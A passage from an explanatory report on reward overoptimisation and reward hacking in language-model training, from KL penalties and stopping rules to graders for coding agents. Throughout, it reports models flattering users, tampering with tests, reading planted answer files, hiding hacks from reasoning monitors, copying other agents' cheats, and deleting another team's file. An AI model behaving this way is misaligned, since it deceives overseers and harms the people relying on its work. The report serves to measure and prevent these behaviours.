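With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is at $d = 4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20. If $\beta$ were 0.35 instead, the peak would be at a divergence of about 41. A small error in fitting $\beta$ to the early part of a run can therefore move the predicted peak a long way. But the curve is fairly flat near the top, so stopping at 20 when the true peak was at 41 would lose only about 5 per cent of the gain.

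KL divergence also grows at very different rates in the two methods. Best-of-$n$ searches close to the starting policy, so its divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, each step builds on the last, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A safe KL limit for one method therefore can't be used to infer a safe limit for the other.

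### Newer runs

The rise and fall also appears with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a medical model whose reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Its score on a separate, harder test peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score rose to 72 per cent. By step 600 the gap had widened from 29 to 44 points.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes a model trained to search for information and answer questions. At step 1,000 its reward was about 0.50, but the share of its answers that exactly matched the correct one had fallen from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. Doubling the maximum answer length didn't help. The reward added up separate points for searching, citing sources, following the format and answering correctly, and the model could earn most of them without answering correctly.

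A flawed proxy doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It ranks answers exactly as the true reward does, so selecting harder for high scores can't lower the average quality of the answers. A developer who stopped every run at a fixed point would therefore cut some short unnecessarily.

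### What the KL penalty does

In the 2022 experiment, policies trained with a KL penalty settled closer to their starting point. But at any given divergence from that point, the penalty raised the proxy score without changing the gold score. Gao and colleagues concluded that the penalty acted like early stopping, but warned that this could depend on their training settings.

A later result shows why a weaker penalty leads to more reward hacking. Under a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{M/\lambda}$, where $M$ is the reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use this to write the change in any trusted measure $G$ as a covariance under the starting policy:

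$$\text{expected goal gain} = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(G,\ \frac{e^{M/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{M/\lambda}]}\right)$$

A developer can therefore estimate the gain before training, using only answers from the untrained model. Suppose the untrained model gives three answers, each 33 per cent of the time. They are worth 0, 1 and 2, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1 per cent of the time, the untrained model gives an answer that is worth 0 but that the reward model scores at 5.

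| KL penalty $\lambda$ | Share of worthless high scorers | Average reward | Average goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 3% | 1.27 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 6% | 1.56 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 29% | 2.56 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 4.73 | 0.16 |

The forecast works only if the sample contains the flaw, and a sample of 100 answers would miss this one 37 per cent of the time. The forecast also assumes that training finds the best policy for the penalty. In tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit, but reinforcement learning gained substantially less reward for the same divergence.

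The KL penalty also slows training, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that some recent developers have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. Ackermann and colleagues instead penalise the size of the training gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes as the policy changes. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the answer changes the reward a lot. This penalty worked better than a KL penalty in their experiments, but their theory doesn't rule out a policy settling on a broad region that the reward model scores wrongly throughout.

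### Several reward models, or fresh ones

Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Suppose five models score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score a second answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher average, 3 against 2.5, but it ranks below the second if the developer uses the lowest score (2 against 2.5) or subtracts half the variance of the scores from the average (1 against 2.5).

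Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these methods with a gold model and open language models. In some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. For best-of-n, neither cautious method overoptimised up to 12,500 samples, but plain averaging did when the labels were noisy. For reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably worsened the results.

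All five reward models learned from the same data, so they could share mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found reward hacks that ensembles failed to prevent for this reason. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from pretraining onwards rather than only in fine-tuning. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that training on a large enough ensemble gives the same result as training on the true reward if the models' errors are unbiased and not shared.

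A developer can also collect new human judgements of the policy's latest answers during training and retrain the reward model on them. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal part of the distance $d$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \ln k$. In the earlier illustration, four rounds would raise the score at $d = 4.5$ from 1.8 to 4.3.

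That is probably optimistic. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that overoptimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds. But the policy's starting point in each round mattered, and with some starting points it often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that each extra round also brings a smaller improvement.

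### A stopping rule from geometry

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain the peak geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They treat each policy as a point in a space with many dimensions. The point's coordinates are the policy's visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function defines a direction in which reward rises fastest.

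Training moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the solid, this also raises the goal as long as the proxy and goal directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face, and the new direction may lower the goal.

For example, let $x$ be the amount of careful work, which can't exceed 1, and $y$ the amount of padding, which can't exceed 2. The proxy is $2x + y$ and the goal is $2x - y$. Starting from zero, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to add two units of work for each unit of padding. Training does this until $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$, where the proxy is 2.5 and the goal is 1.5. Careful work can't increase any further, so training then adds only padding until $y = 2$, where the proxy is 4 and the goal is back to 0.

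The stopping rule follows from the angles. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that the designer thinks could separate the proxy from the goal, and $\varphi$ the angle between the policy's current movement and the proxy. In the worst case, the goal is $\varphi + \theta$ away from the movement, so it falls if that total exceeds 90 degrees. This is the same as $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$, and $\cos\varphi$ is the current rate of proxy gain as a share of the fastest possible rate. The designer should therefore stop when

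$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times \text{fastest possible rate}$$

In the example, the proxy can rise at a rate of at most $\sqrt5$, or 2.24. Adding only padding raises it at a rate of 1, which is 0.45 of the maximum. The true angle between proxy and goal is 53 degrees, whose sine is 0.8. A designer who knew this would stop as soon as careful work reached its limit, because 0.45 is less than 0.8. A designer who assumed the angle was at most 20 degrees, whose sine is 0.34, would continue because 0.45 is greater than 0.34, and would lose the whole gain.

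The rule can also stop training too soon, because it guards against a loss on any goal within the angle. If the true goal were $x + 2y$, only 37 degrees from the proxy, stopping there would leave its value at 2, when further training would have raised it to 5.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated rewards. Performance on the intended goal rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for language models. Their stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. Calculating the distance moved also takes a lot of computation in large environments. The rule is most useful where a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement.

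### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A second statement, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

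Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. On quality alone, the honest answer wins. If the reward is 70 per cent quality and 30 per cent approval, the flattering answer wins by 0.76 to 0.71. Stopping earlier might have limited the shift towards flattery, but training would still have pushed in that direction.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to launch. The comparison test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other things, so it partly measured what training on the new reward had already optimised, and was poorly suited to detecting that users' approval no longer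 matched good advice.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests, to consider an optional trial phase for users, and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, and it published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from the effect of the other changes.

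### Warning measures during training

Good measurements of the goal are slow, so researchers have looked for quicker signs that a reward is failing. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tested several by deliberately training an open language model, Qwen3-8B, on a bad reward. The model answered 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question, and a fixed formula scored each answer on its citations, legal jargon and length. The formula ignored whether the answer was correct, but the researchers recorded this.

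Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50 per cent before training to 7.2 per cent afterwards, mostly because the model stopped answering. The share of its responses containing a properly formatted yes or no fell from 90 to 10.9 per cent. Accuracy among those answers rose from 55.6 to 65.7 per cent, but the later figure is based on only about 35 answers.

The researchers prove that abstaining is an optimal response to such a reward. If a model can produce the same citations, jargon and length with or without a final answer, leaving the answer out does not lower its reward. A policy that sometimes replies with a bare "yes" earns less than one that always writes at length.

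Another, more mundane possibility is that the model ran out of room before it reached the answer. The experiment limited responses to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), the reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit, and the instructions put the answer last. Asking for the answer first and capping the reward for length would address this problem. A penalty for not answering would address both this and a learned preference for abstaining.

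Their main warning measure is the correlation between reward and correctness over the latest 128 responses. It should stay near 1 in a healthy run, and a fall towards zero would suggest that higher reward no longer went with correct answers. In this run it hovered near zero throughout and ended at −0.02, which suggests that the reward had little to do with correctness from the start. Calculating it on a few hundred answers before training would have given a more useful warning. The measure is also noisy, since with 128 responses chance alone can put it about 0.17 above or below a true correlation of zero. If every response abstains, it cannot be calculated.

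Sahoo and Shenk also subtract the scaled gain in correctness from the gain in reward. They set the scale using the first tenth of training, when they assume the two move together. That assumption failed on a smaller test of 84 questions, where accuracy fell from 50 per cent at step 15 to 33 per cent at step 45 of 476, still within the first tenth. The KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007, so a developer watching for a large divergence would have missed the problem.

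A third measure, which scores how lawyerly a response looks, rose almost to its maximum and became useless. It depended mainly on length, which already increased the reward. A warning measure should therefore share as few features with the reward as possible.

Wang and colleagues describe stress tests that alter an answer's formatting or its meaning and compare how much each change affects the reward. If formatting affects the reward more than meaning does, recent gains may be superficial. Another method is to monitor the policy's final layer for a sharp drop in the strength of activity, which can mean that the model is ignoring the user's question.

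Ackermann and colleagues saw the training gradient grow as a mathematics model began to exploit its grader. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compared eight overoptimised responses with eight normal ones and found clear differences in the policy's internal activity. Monitoring these signals takes little compute, but there is less evidence on how often they raise false alarms. A developer who adds one of these signals to the reward may train the policy to suppress it while still exploiting the reward.

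### A monitoring procedure

Measuring the goal directly at intervals is more reliable than any of these signals. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a rule that ends training after two consecutive declines on a separate evaluation and keeps the best saved version. The rule caught 99 per cent of the runs that were reward hacking and wrongly stopped 1.5 per cent of the healthy ones, compared with 64.5 per cent when every run was stopped at a fixed point. Waiting for the training loss to level off caught only 38 per cent of the reward-hacking runs.

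The simulated runs had clear peaks or kept improving, which made it easier to decide when to stop. If quality has levelled off and the score changes only by chance, the probability of seeing two declines in a row within ten evaluations is 77 per cent. Stopping then does little harm if the run has finished improving, but it could end a run that would have improved again.

A developer could combine these results as follows.

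1. **Choose a trusted measure before training.** It might be expert ratings or a test with known answers. Keep it out of the reward, and set aside one group of questions for monitoring and another for the final check.
2. **Forecast the gain.** Score a few thousand answers from the untrained model with both the reward model and the trusted measure, then apply the covariance formula. If the forecast shows the goal falling at the planned KL penalty, repair the reward first.
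3. **Save and test versions regularly, especially early on.** In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, testing every 5 per cent of the run saved 24 per cent of the planned computing, while testing every 30 per cent saved less than 1 per cent.
4. **Watch the cheap signals between tests.** A jump in length, abstentions or the training gradient should prompt an extra test of the goal.
5. **Stop after two declines that together are too large to be chance.** Return to the best saved version, then either finish or collect new judgements and retrain the reward model.
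6. **Check the chosen version on the unused questions.** Its monitoring score is probably a little lucky, since it was the highest of many. Have experts read some of its answers as well, and let them block the release.

Step 5 can require many graded answers. The medical model in *Rubric Dropout* lost about three points after its peak. If each answer were graded pass or fail, a developer would need about 1,900 answers per version to tell a drop of that size from chance, or roughly 37,000 for twenty versions. Asking every version the same questions would reduce that number.

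The procedure's main weakness is that it needs a trusted measure of the goal, and reward models exist because such measures are scarce. A developer can use a much better measure for occasional tests than for millions of training answers, but the better measure is still a proxy. The gold model that preferred a pothole to a sponge was a proxy, and so was the approval of users who liked the GPT-4o update. If the trusted measure shares the reward's fault, both scores will keep rising and the developer will see no reason to stop.

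## Building automatic graders for AI agents and measuring how often they are gamed

Automatic graders apply the same standard to every attempt, so they are an attractive alternative to learned reward models for tasks such as coding. But an agent has more ways to game a grader than a chatbot has to game a reward model, because it can open files, run programs and sometimes search the internet. Any of these may let it earn the reward faster than it would by doing the task.

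### Why tests are still proxies

Tests became a standard reward for coding because they cost little to run at scale and check what a program does rather than how convincing it looks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, compares tests with AI judges and human experts. Tests are inexpensive and fairly hard to exploit, but they capture only a small part of what the user wanted. AI judges capture more of it at low cost, but a model that keeps improving learns to exploit them. Human experts capture what the user wanted and are hard to exploit, but they are expensive.

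Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists and tests it on three lists. A program that only stored the correct answers for those three lists would pass. More tests would make this harder, but no finite set of tests covers every list. No automatic procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as specified (Rice's theorem, 1953). Developers can still prove particular programs correct, but somebody first has to write down what "correct" means, and users often notice that the definition omits something only when they see a program get it wrong.

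A grader that passes some incorrect programs does more harm on harder tasks. Suppose it passes every correct program and 5 per cent of incorrect ones. If the agent solves 10 per cent of its tasks, about 31 per cent of its rewards go to incorrect programs. If it solves only 1 per cent, the figure is 83 per cent, so training mostly reinforces incorrect programs even though the grader has not changed.

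### Matching the tests to the task

The Qwen Team builds coding tasks from real repairs to open-source projects. Its software separates each repair from the tests that came with it, restores the project to its earlier state, and confirms that the tests fail on the old version and pass on the repaired one. This shows that the tests can detect the original repair, but they may still check for something that the project's maintainers settled in a private discussion and that the agent's instructions leave out.

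Mismatches between a task and its grader are common. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) cites a review of SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tasks, in which annotators flagged 38.3 per cent of the sampled tasks for vague problem statements and 61.1 per cent for tests that might reject valid solutions. An agent that faces such a test has to guess which solutions the grader will accept, and training then rewards it for guessing well.

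The Qwen Team used an AI agent to screen tasks for unclear instructions and for tests that didn't match the instructions, then compared its verdicts with those of human annotators. The agent's F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms, was about 95 out of 100 for unclear instructions and at best 81 for mismatched tests. Tasks that no attempt had solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks that agents usually solved, so a developer should inspect an unsolved task before calling it difficult.

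Zeng and colleagues created a benchmark of 69 long projects, each with 5 to 15 steps in which the agent builds on its own earlier code. They took every step from material that already defined the correct behaviour, such as a programming language's specification and its official test suite, and wrote both the instructions and the grader from it. The grader checks almost only the program's outward behaviour, so it does not penalise an unusual internal design. Long projects need such careful grading because the grader could reject correct work at any step.

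### Keeping the grader and the answers out of reach

A grader for code has to run that code, which gives the agent's program a chance to interfere with the grading. Zeng and colleagues therefore treat every submission as potentially hostile. Their grader works on a copy of the agent's files in a separate container (an isolated software environment). It rebuilds the program from source code and runs it without permission to read the expected answers or change the score. The score is zero if the build fails or fewer tests run than expected, so an agent gains nothing by preventing the tests from running.

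Answers can also leak, because a task based on a public project has a solution somewhere on the internet and often in the project's recorded history. The Qwen Team deletes any history later than the original repair and cuts off network access where the task doesn't need it. Zeng and colleagues did the same for 56 of their 69 projects, leaving only the connection to the AI model. They give agents some public tests to check their understanding but hide most of the graded ones. When they measure speed, they generate new inputs at grading time. Where an official test suite is public, they add altered versions whose answers no agent can have memorised.

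Hidden tests also catch honest misunderstandings. One agent wrote a page-layout program that passed every public test but got the size of floats (elements that text wraps around) wrong. There were two public tests of floats and 22 hidden ones. The agents' own reports were a poor substitute for hidden tests. When an agent called a step complete and mentioned no shortcomings, the step still failed 57 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for all steps.

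### Checking how the agent got its result

Even a well-secured test checks only the finished work. After removing the known leaks, the Qwen Team reviewed the recorded actions of one of its models. On average, 60 per cent of attempts passed. When the agent tampered with the tests, only 47 per cent passed, perhaps partly because agents resort to tampering on tasks they can't solve. The agent retrieved an existing solution in only 4.3 per cent of attempts, but 72 per cent of those passed, so training would tend to reinforce that behaviour.

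To fix this, the team used a monitor that reads the log of each attempt, including the commands, the files opened and the network requests, and reduces the reward if it finds a known pattern of looking up the answer. At intervals during training, an AI reviewer searches recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team adds any that recur to the monitor's list of known patterns. The results below are averages over three sets of coding tasks.

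| Share of attempts | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed using a shortcut on the list | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have preferred the model trained without the monitor, although far fewer of its passes were honest. But the monitor both shaped the training and determined which passes counted as honest, so a shortcut it couldn't detect would appear in the table as an improvement. People could check for this by reading a random sample of the passes it counted as honest.

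### When the grader is itself an AI agent

Some requests, such as those for web pages, are too open-ended for a fixed set of tests. The Qwen Team first graded web pages with AI judges that saw the code and screenshots, but models in training learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. A different judge, which scored recordings of the page responding to clicks and typing in a browser, avoided this problem.

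The team had an AI agent grade complete software projects, then compared its scores with those from the projects' original tests. At first the agent often read the code without running it. In other trials it fixed faults in the code before scoring it, or argued that a failed test didn't matter. With clearer instructions, it chose the best of up to four projects in 67.4 per cent of cases, up from 57.9 per cent. An even longer list of rules lowered this to 59.6 per cent.

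The improvement was smaller than it seems. The average test score lost through wrong choices was 0.086 out of 1 with the first set of instructions and 0.089 with the set that led the agent to choose best most often. With that set, the agent made fewer mistakes, but they were larger. A developer who uses such a grader to pick a single winner should measure both how often it chooses wrongly and how much score is lost as a result.

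### Attacking the grader before using it

During development, Zeng and colleagues wrote submissions designed to earn credit without doing the work, and several early graders accepted them. In one speed test, a submission that reused stored results appeared 194 times faster than the original code, while the genuine reference solution was 38 times faster. For each successful attack, they added a check and tested it on both the attack and the genuine solution, because a new check might also reject honest work.

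Another precaution is to keep a second, stricter grader out of training and use it for audits. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) used such a grader with a list of three known tricks. A submission counted as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of the tricks, passed the ordinary grader and failed the strict one. This rule avoids counting correct programs as hacks because they happen to contain suspicious code, but it misses any trick outside the list. Some of the models stored the answers to particular test cases, and the strict grader passed those programs too.

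### Planting shortcuts and counting who takes them

Researchers have usually measured how often agents cheat by having people or AI judges read transcripts, but people are slow and AI judges are unreliable. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) instead planted shortcuts in tasks and had software record whether agents used them. They added a simulated file system to 21 text games. In single-player games such as Wordle, the file system contained the answer, and some of these games also had a bug in their rules that an agent could exploit. In two-player games, an agent could read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw.

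Twelve models used the planted shortcuts in an average of 17.2 per cent of trials, with rates from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. How often a model used one shortcut poorly predicted how often it used another. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden answer but exploited bugs in 28 per cent of trials. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 per cent of trials but tampered with what the opponent saw in 5.7 per cent.

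In further experiments with some of these models, the models generally cheated more as the games became harder. Forbidding cheating reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning made little difference, though two models cheated less. When models played ten games in a row and remembered the earlier ones, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

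Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 realistic command-line tasks. They added a folder containing the reference solution and the grader's tests to each task, as if somebody had left it there by accident. They logged every access to those files. Five models attempted each task under five sets of instructions, for a total of 2,225 runs, of which 2,183 finished. The table gives the share of finished runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

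| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told of a possible information leak | Told not to access solution or test files | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

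The second column is the most realistic, since a developer can't warn an agent about a flaw nobody has found. The general warning roughly halved the rate for four models. Gemini's rate rose by 12 points. That could be chance, with fewer than 90 runs in each condition, but there is no sign that the warning helped Gemini. In one run under the strictest rule, GLM executed files from the forbidden folder, then reasoned that the rule banned only reading them.

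After 88 runs without an incident, a true rate of about 3 per cent is still plausible. The software also recorded only the planted shortcuts, so it counted agents that gamed a task in another way as honest.

### Why rates from different tests don't compare

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, reported that OpenAI's o3 hacked its reward in 30 per cent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Cheating rates vary widely among newer models. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares 20 models on 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

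All the models faced the same scenarios, so a gap that wide reflects a real difference in how they behave there. Current training therefore doesn't inevitably produce frequent cheating, although the gap doesn't show which part of the training makes the difference. A model's developer isn't a reliable guide to its score either, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 per cent.

Small gaps mean much less, because each result is the average of 25 scenario rates and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. A model that cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario, and nowhere else, would score 0.8 per cent. One more such run would double its score, so Astra's lead over GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1 per cent, could easily be luck. The average also hides how the cheating is distributed. A model that always cheats in only one scenario scores 4 per cent, the same as a model that cheats 4 per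 cent of the time in every scenario, but the first model's problem is much easier to find and fix.

Tests define gaming differently. Gray Swan counts overstepping a boundary as well as fooling a scorer. In one of its examples, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. The terminal test would not record this, because the agent opened no planted file.

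The same models can also rank differently on different benchmarks. Roth and colleagues ran four of the five models from their terminal tasks on two older benchmarks, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on the terminal tasks but least often on ImpossibleBench, which contains tests that contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. All four models cheated on 78 to 100 per cent of ImpossibleBench's impossible tasks, but none cheated on more than 2 per cent of EvilGenie's coding tasks.

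The measured rate of cheating also depends on the unit counted. In the text games, a trial consisted of three games and counted as cheating if the agent cheated in any of them. If cheating were independent across games, a rate of 17.2 per cent per trial would be about 6 per cent per game.

Finally, the measured rate of cheating depends on how thoroughly the attempts are audited. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Earlier audits of similar tests had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs and 3.4 per cent of successful attempts, but this one found it in 37.1 per cent of passes under ordinary instructions. Removing those passes cut the average success rate from 41.5 to 26.1 per cent. Explicit prohibitions and warnings reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more, and the remaining cheating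 shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

NIST, the US standards agency, says its figures count what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. It makes sense to read all of these numbers that way. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports finding cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. A developer who wants a cheating rate for a particular product has to measure it on that product's tasks, with its instructions and tools.

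### What learning to cheat does elsewhere

A model that learns to game coding tests can also start to misbehave in other ways. In the 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments that the company had used for its production models. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and attempt sabotage, none of which the training had rewarded.

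Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating worked, and so did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. In the second case, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. Similarly, in the insecure-code experiment, harmless reasons for writing the code prevented the wider misbehaviour. Both results suggest that a model generalises from what its behaviour seems to mean as well as from the behaviour itself.

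The researchers had supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), an Anthropic study from August 2026 also found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

Hu and colleagues used a similar method to study the cheating itself in four small open models. When the instructions described the tricks, all four models learned to use them during training. Instructions that prohibited the tricks delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. When the models had instead learned about the tricks from earlier training documents, two of them concealed or disguised nearly all their confirmed hacks in their written reasoning, and the other two did so for about 30 per cent of theirs. A developer who monitors only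 the reasoning would therefore miss many hacks that are visible in the code.

### How shortcuts spread between agents

Companies increasingly have several agents work on one project and read each other's code and plans. Hu and colleagues tested whether an agent trained to cheat could influence agents without that training. They showed each new agent ten of the cheating agent's passing submissions, then gave it a different task. When the trick looked like ordinary testing software, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 84.9 per cent of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 per cent. A cruder trick spread much less, with Claude Opus 4.7 using it in 18.6 per cent of its submissions.

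GPT-5.5's rate was low at first, but it used the trick in about a quarter of cases when its first attempt failed and the grader returned the error messages. Cheating also spread through written plans, from planning agents to the agents that carried them out.

Whether a trick dies out or takes over depends on how many honest solutions compete with it. Let $x$ be the share of hacks among the passing submissions that agents hand on, and suppose each new agent sees $k$ of them. When $x$ is small, the chance that one of the $k$ is a hack is about $kx$. If the agent then adopts the trick with probability $\theta$, hacks make up $k\theta x$ of all new attempts. Dividing by $u$, the share of attempts that pass honestly when there is no hack to copy, gives the next share:

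$$x_{\text{next}} \approx \frac{k\theta}{u}\,x$$

The trick spreads if the fraction exceeds 1. Suppose each agent sees five submissions and, when only one of them uses the trick, copies it 10 per cent of the time. On easy tasks, where 80 per cent of honest attempts pass, the fraction is about 0.6 and the trick becomes rarer. On hard tasks, where only 30 per cent pass, it is about 1.7 and the trick spreads. In some of the experiments on hard tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro agents passed on one trick increasingly often and wrote increasingly persuasive justifications for it in their code comments.

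Rejecting a cheat may not stop other agents from copying it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent of agents cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. The 34 per cent figure is hard to interpret alone, because agents with no cheat to copy cheated at rates from 2 to 33 per cent, depending on the experiment.

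Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on new work. On a new problem with no shared record, 70 per cent of them cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. The results suggest that it is better to delete a rejected cheat from the agents' shared files than to leave it there with a label.

Hu and colleagues found that a separate reviewing agent blocked most hacks before delivery, though it also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers were more lenient when they could see that the submission had passed the original grader. A reviewer should therefore judge the work without seeing the original grader's result.

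### Is reward hacking a clear enough idea to measure?

Some of these rates may reflect unclear instructions more than a readiness to cheat. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to win a game of chess. The instructions said the test would measure "your ability", and a strong chess program was available on the same computer. Astra used the program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final answer. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability.

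Hoang then added a definition saying that the decisions must come from the model's own thinking. Astra read it, did not use the chess program and lost all five games. To find the smallest change that would work, Hoang also tried 41 versions of the instructions three times each, then tested the five most promising in ten new games each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced use of the program to one game in ten. The new games guard against choosing a wording that had done well in the first three by luck. The samples are small, and five games without the program would alone be compatible with a true rate of use as high as 45 per cent, but a drop from 20 games out of 20 is far too large to be chance.

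Brendan Long, replying to Hoang, objected that a user has to know beforehand that the agent will do what they meant. Trying 41 wordings is possible in an experiment where someone already knows which behaviour is wrong. It doesn't help with a flaw nobody has thought of, which is when a developer most needs the agent to infer the intention correctly.

The terminal experiment can help separate ambiguity from disobedience. Roth and colleagues write that the note in the planted folder tells agents not to explore it, but the text in their appendix says only what the files are for. An agent that opened them without a further warning had therefore broken no stated rule. In one run, Claude Opus 5 opened them, told the user in its final report and offered to redo the task without the file. Its rate fell from 30.7 per cent to zero once the instructions prohibited reading the folder, so ambiguity could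 account for much of the original figure. Gemini's rate under the same prohibition was 16.3 per cent, which is much harder to excuse.

Anyone deciding whether to trust an agent needs that distinction, and should measure the rate again after stating the rule plainly. The builder of a grader has the simpler question of whether the reward goes to the intended work. If a chess test is meant to reward reasoning but rewards borrowed moves, training will produce more borrowing, whatever the agent understood by "ability".

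## Paying tokens for trades, accounts and posts

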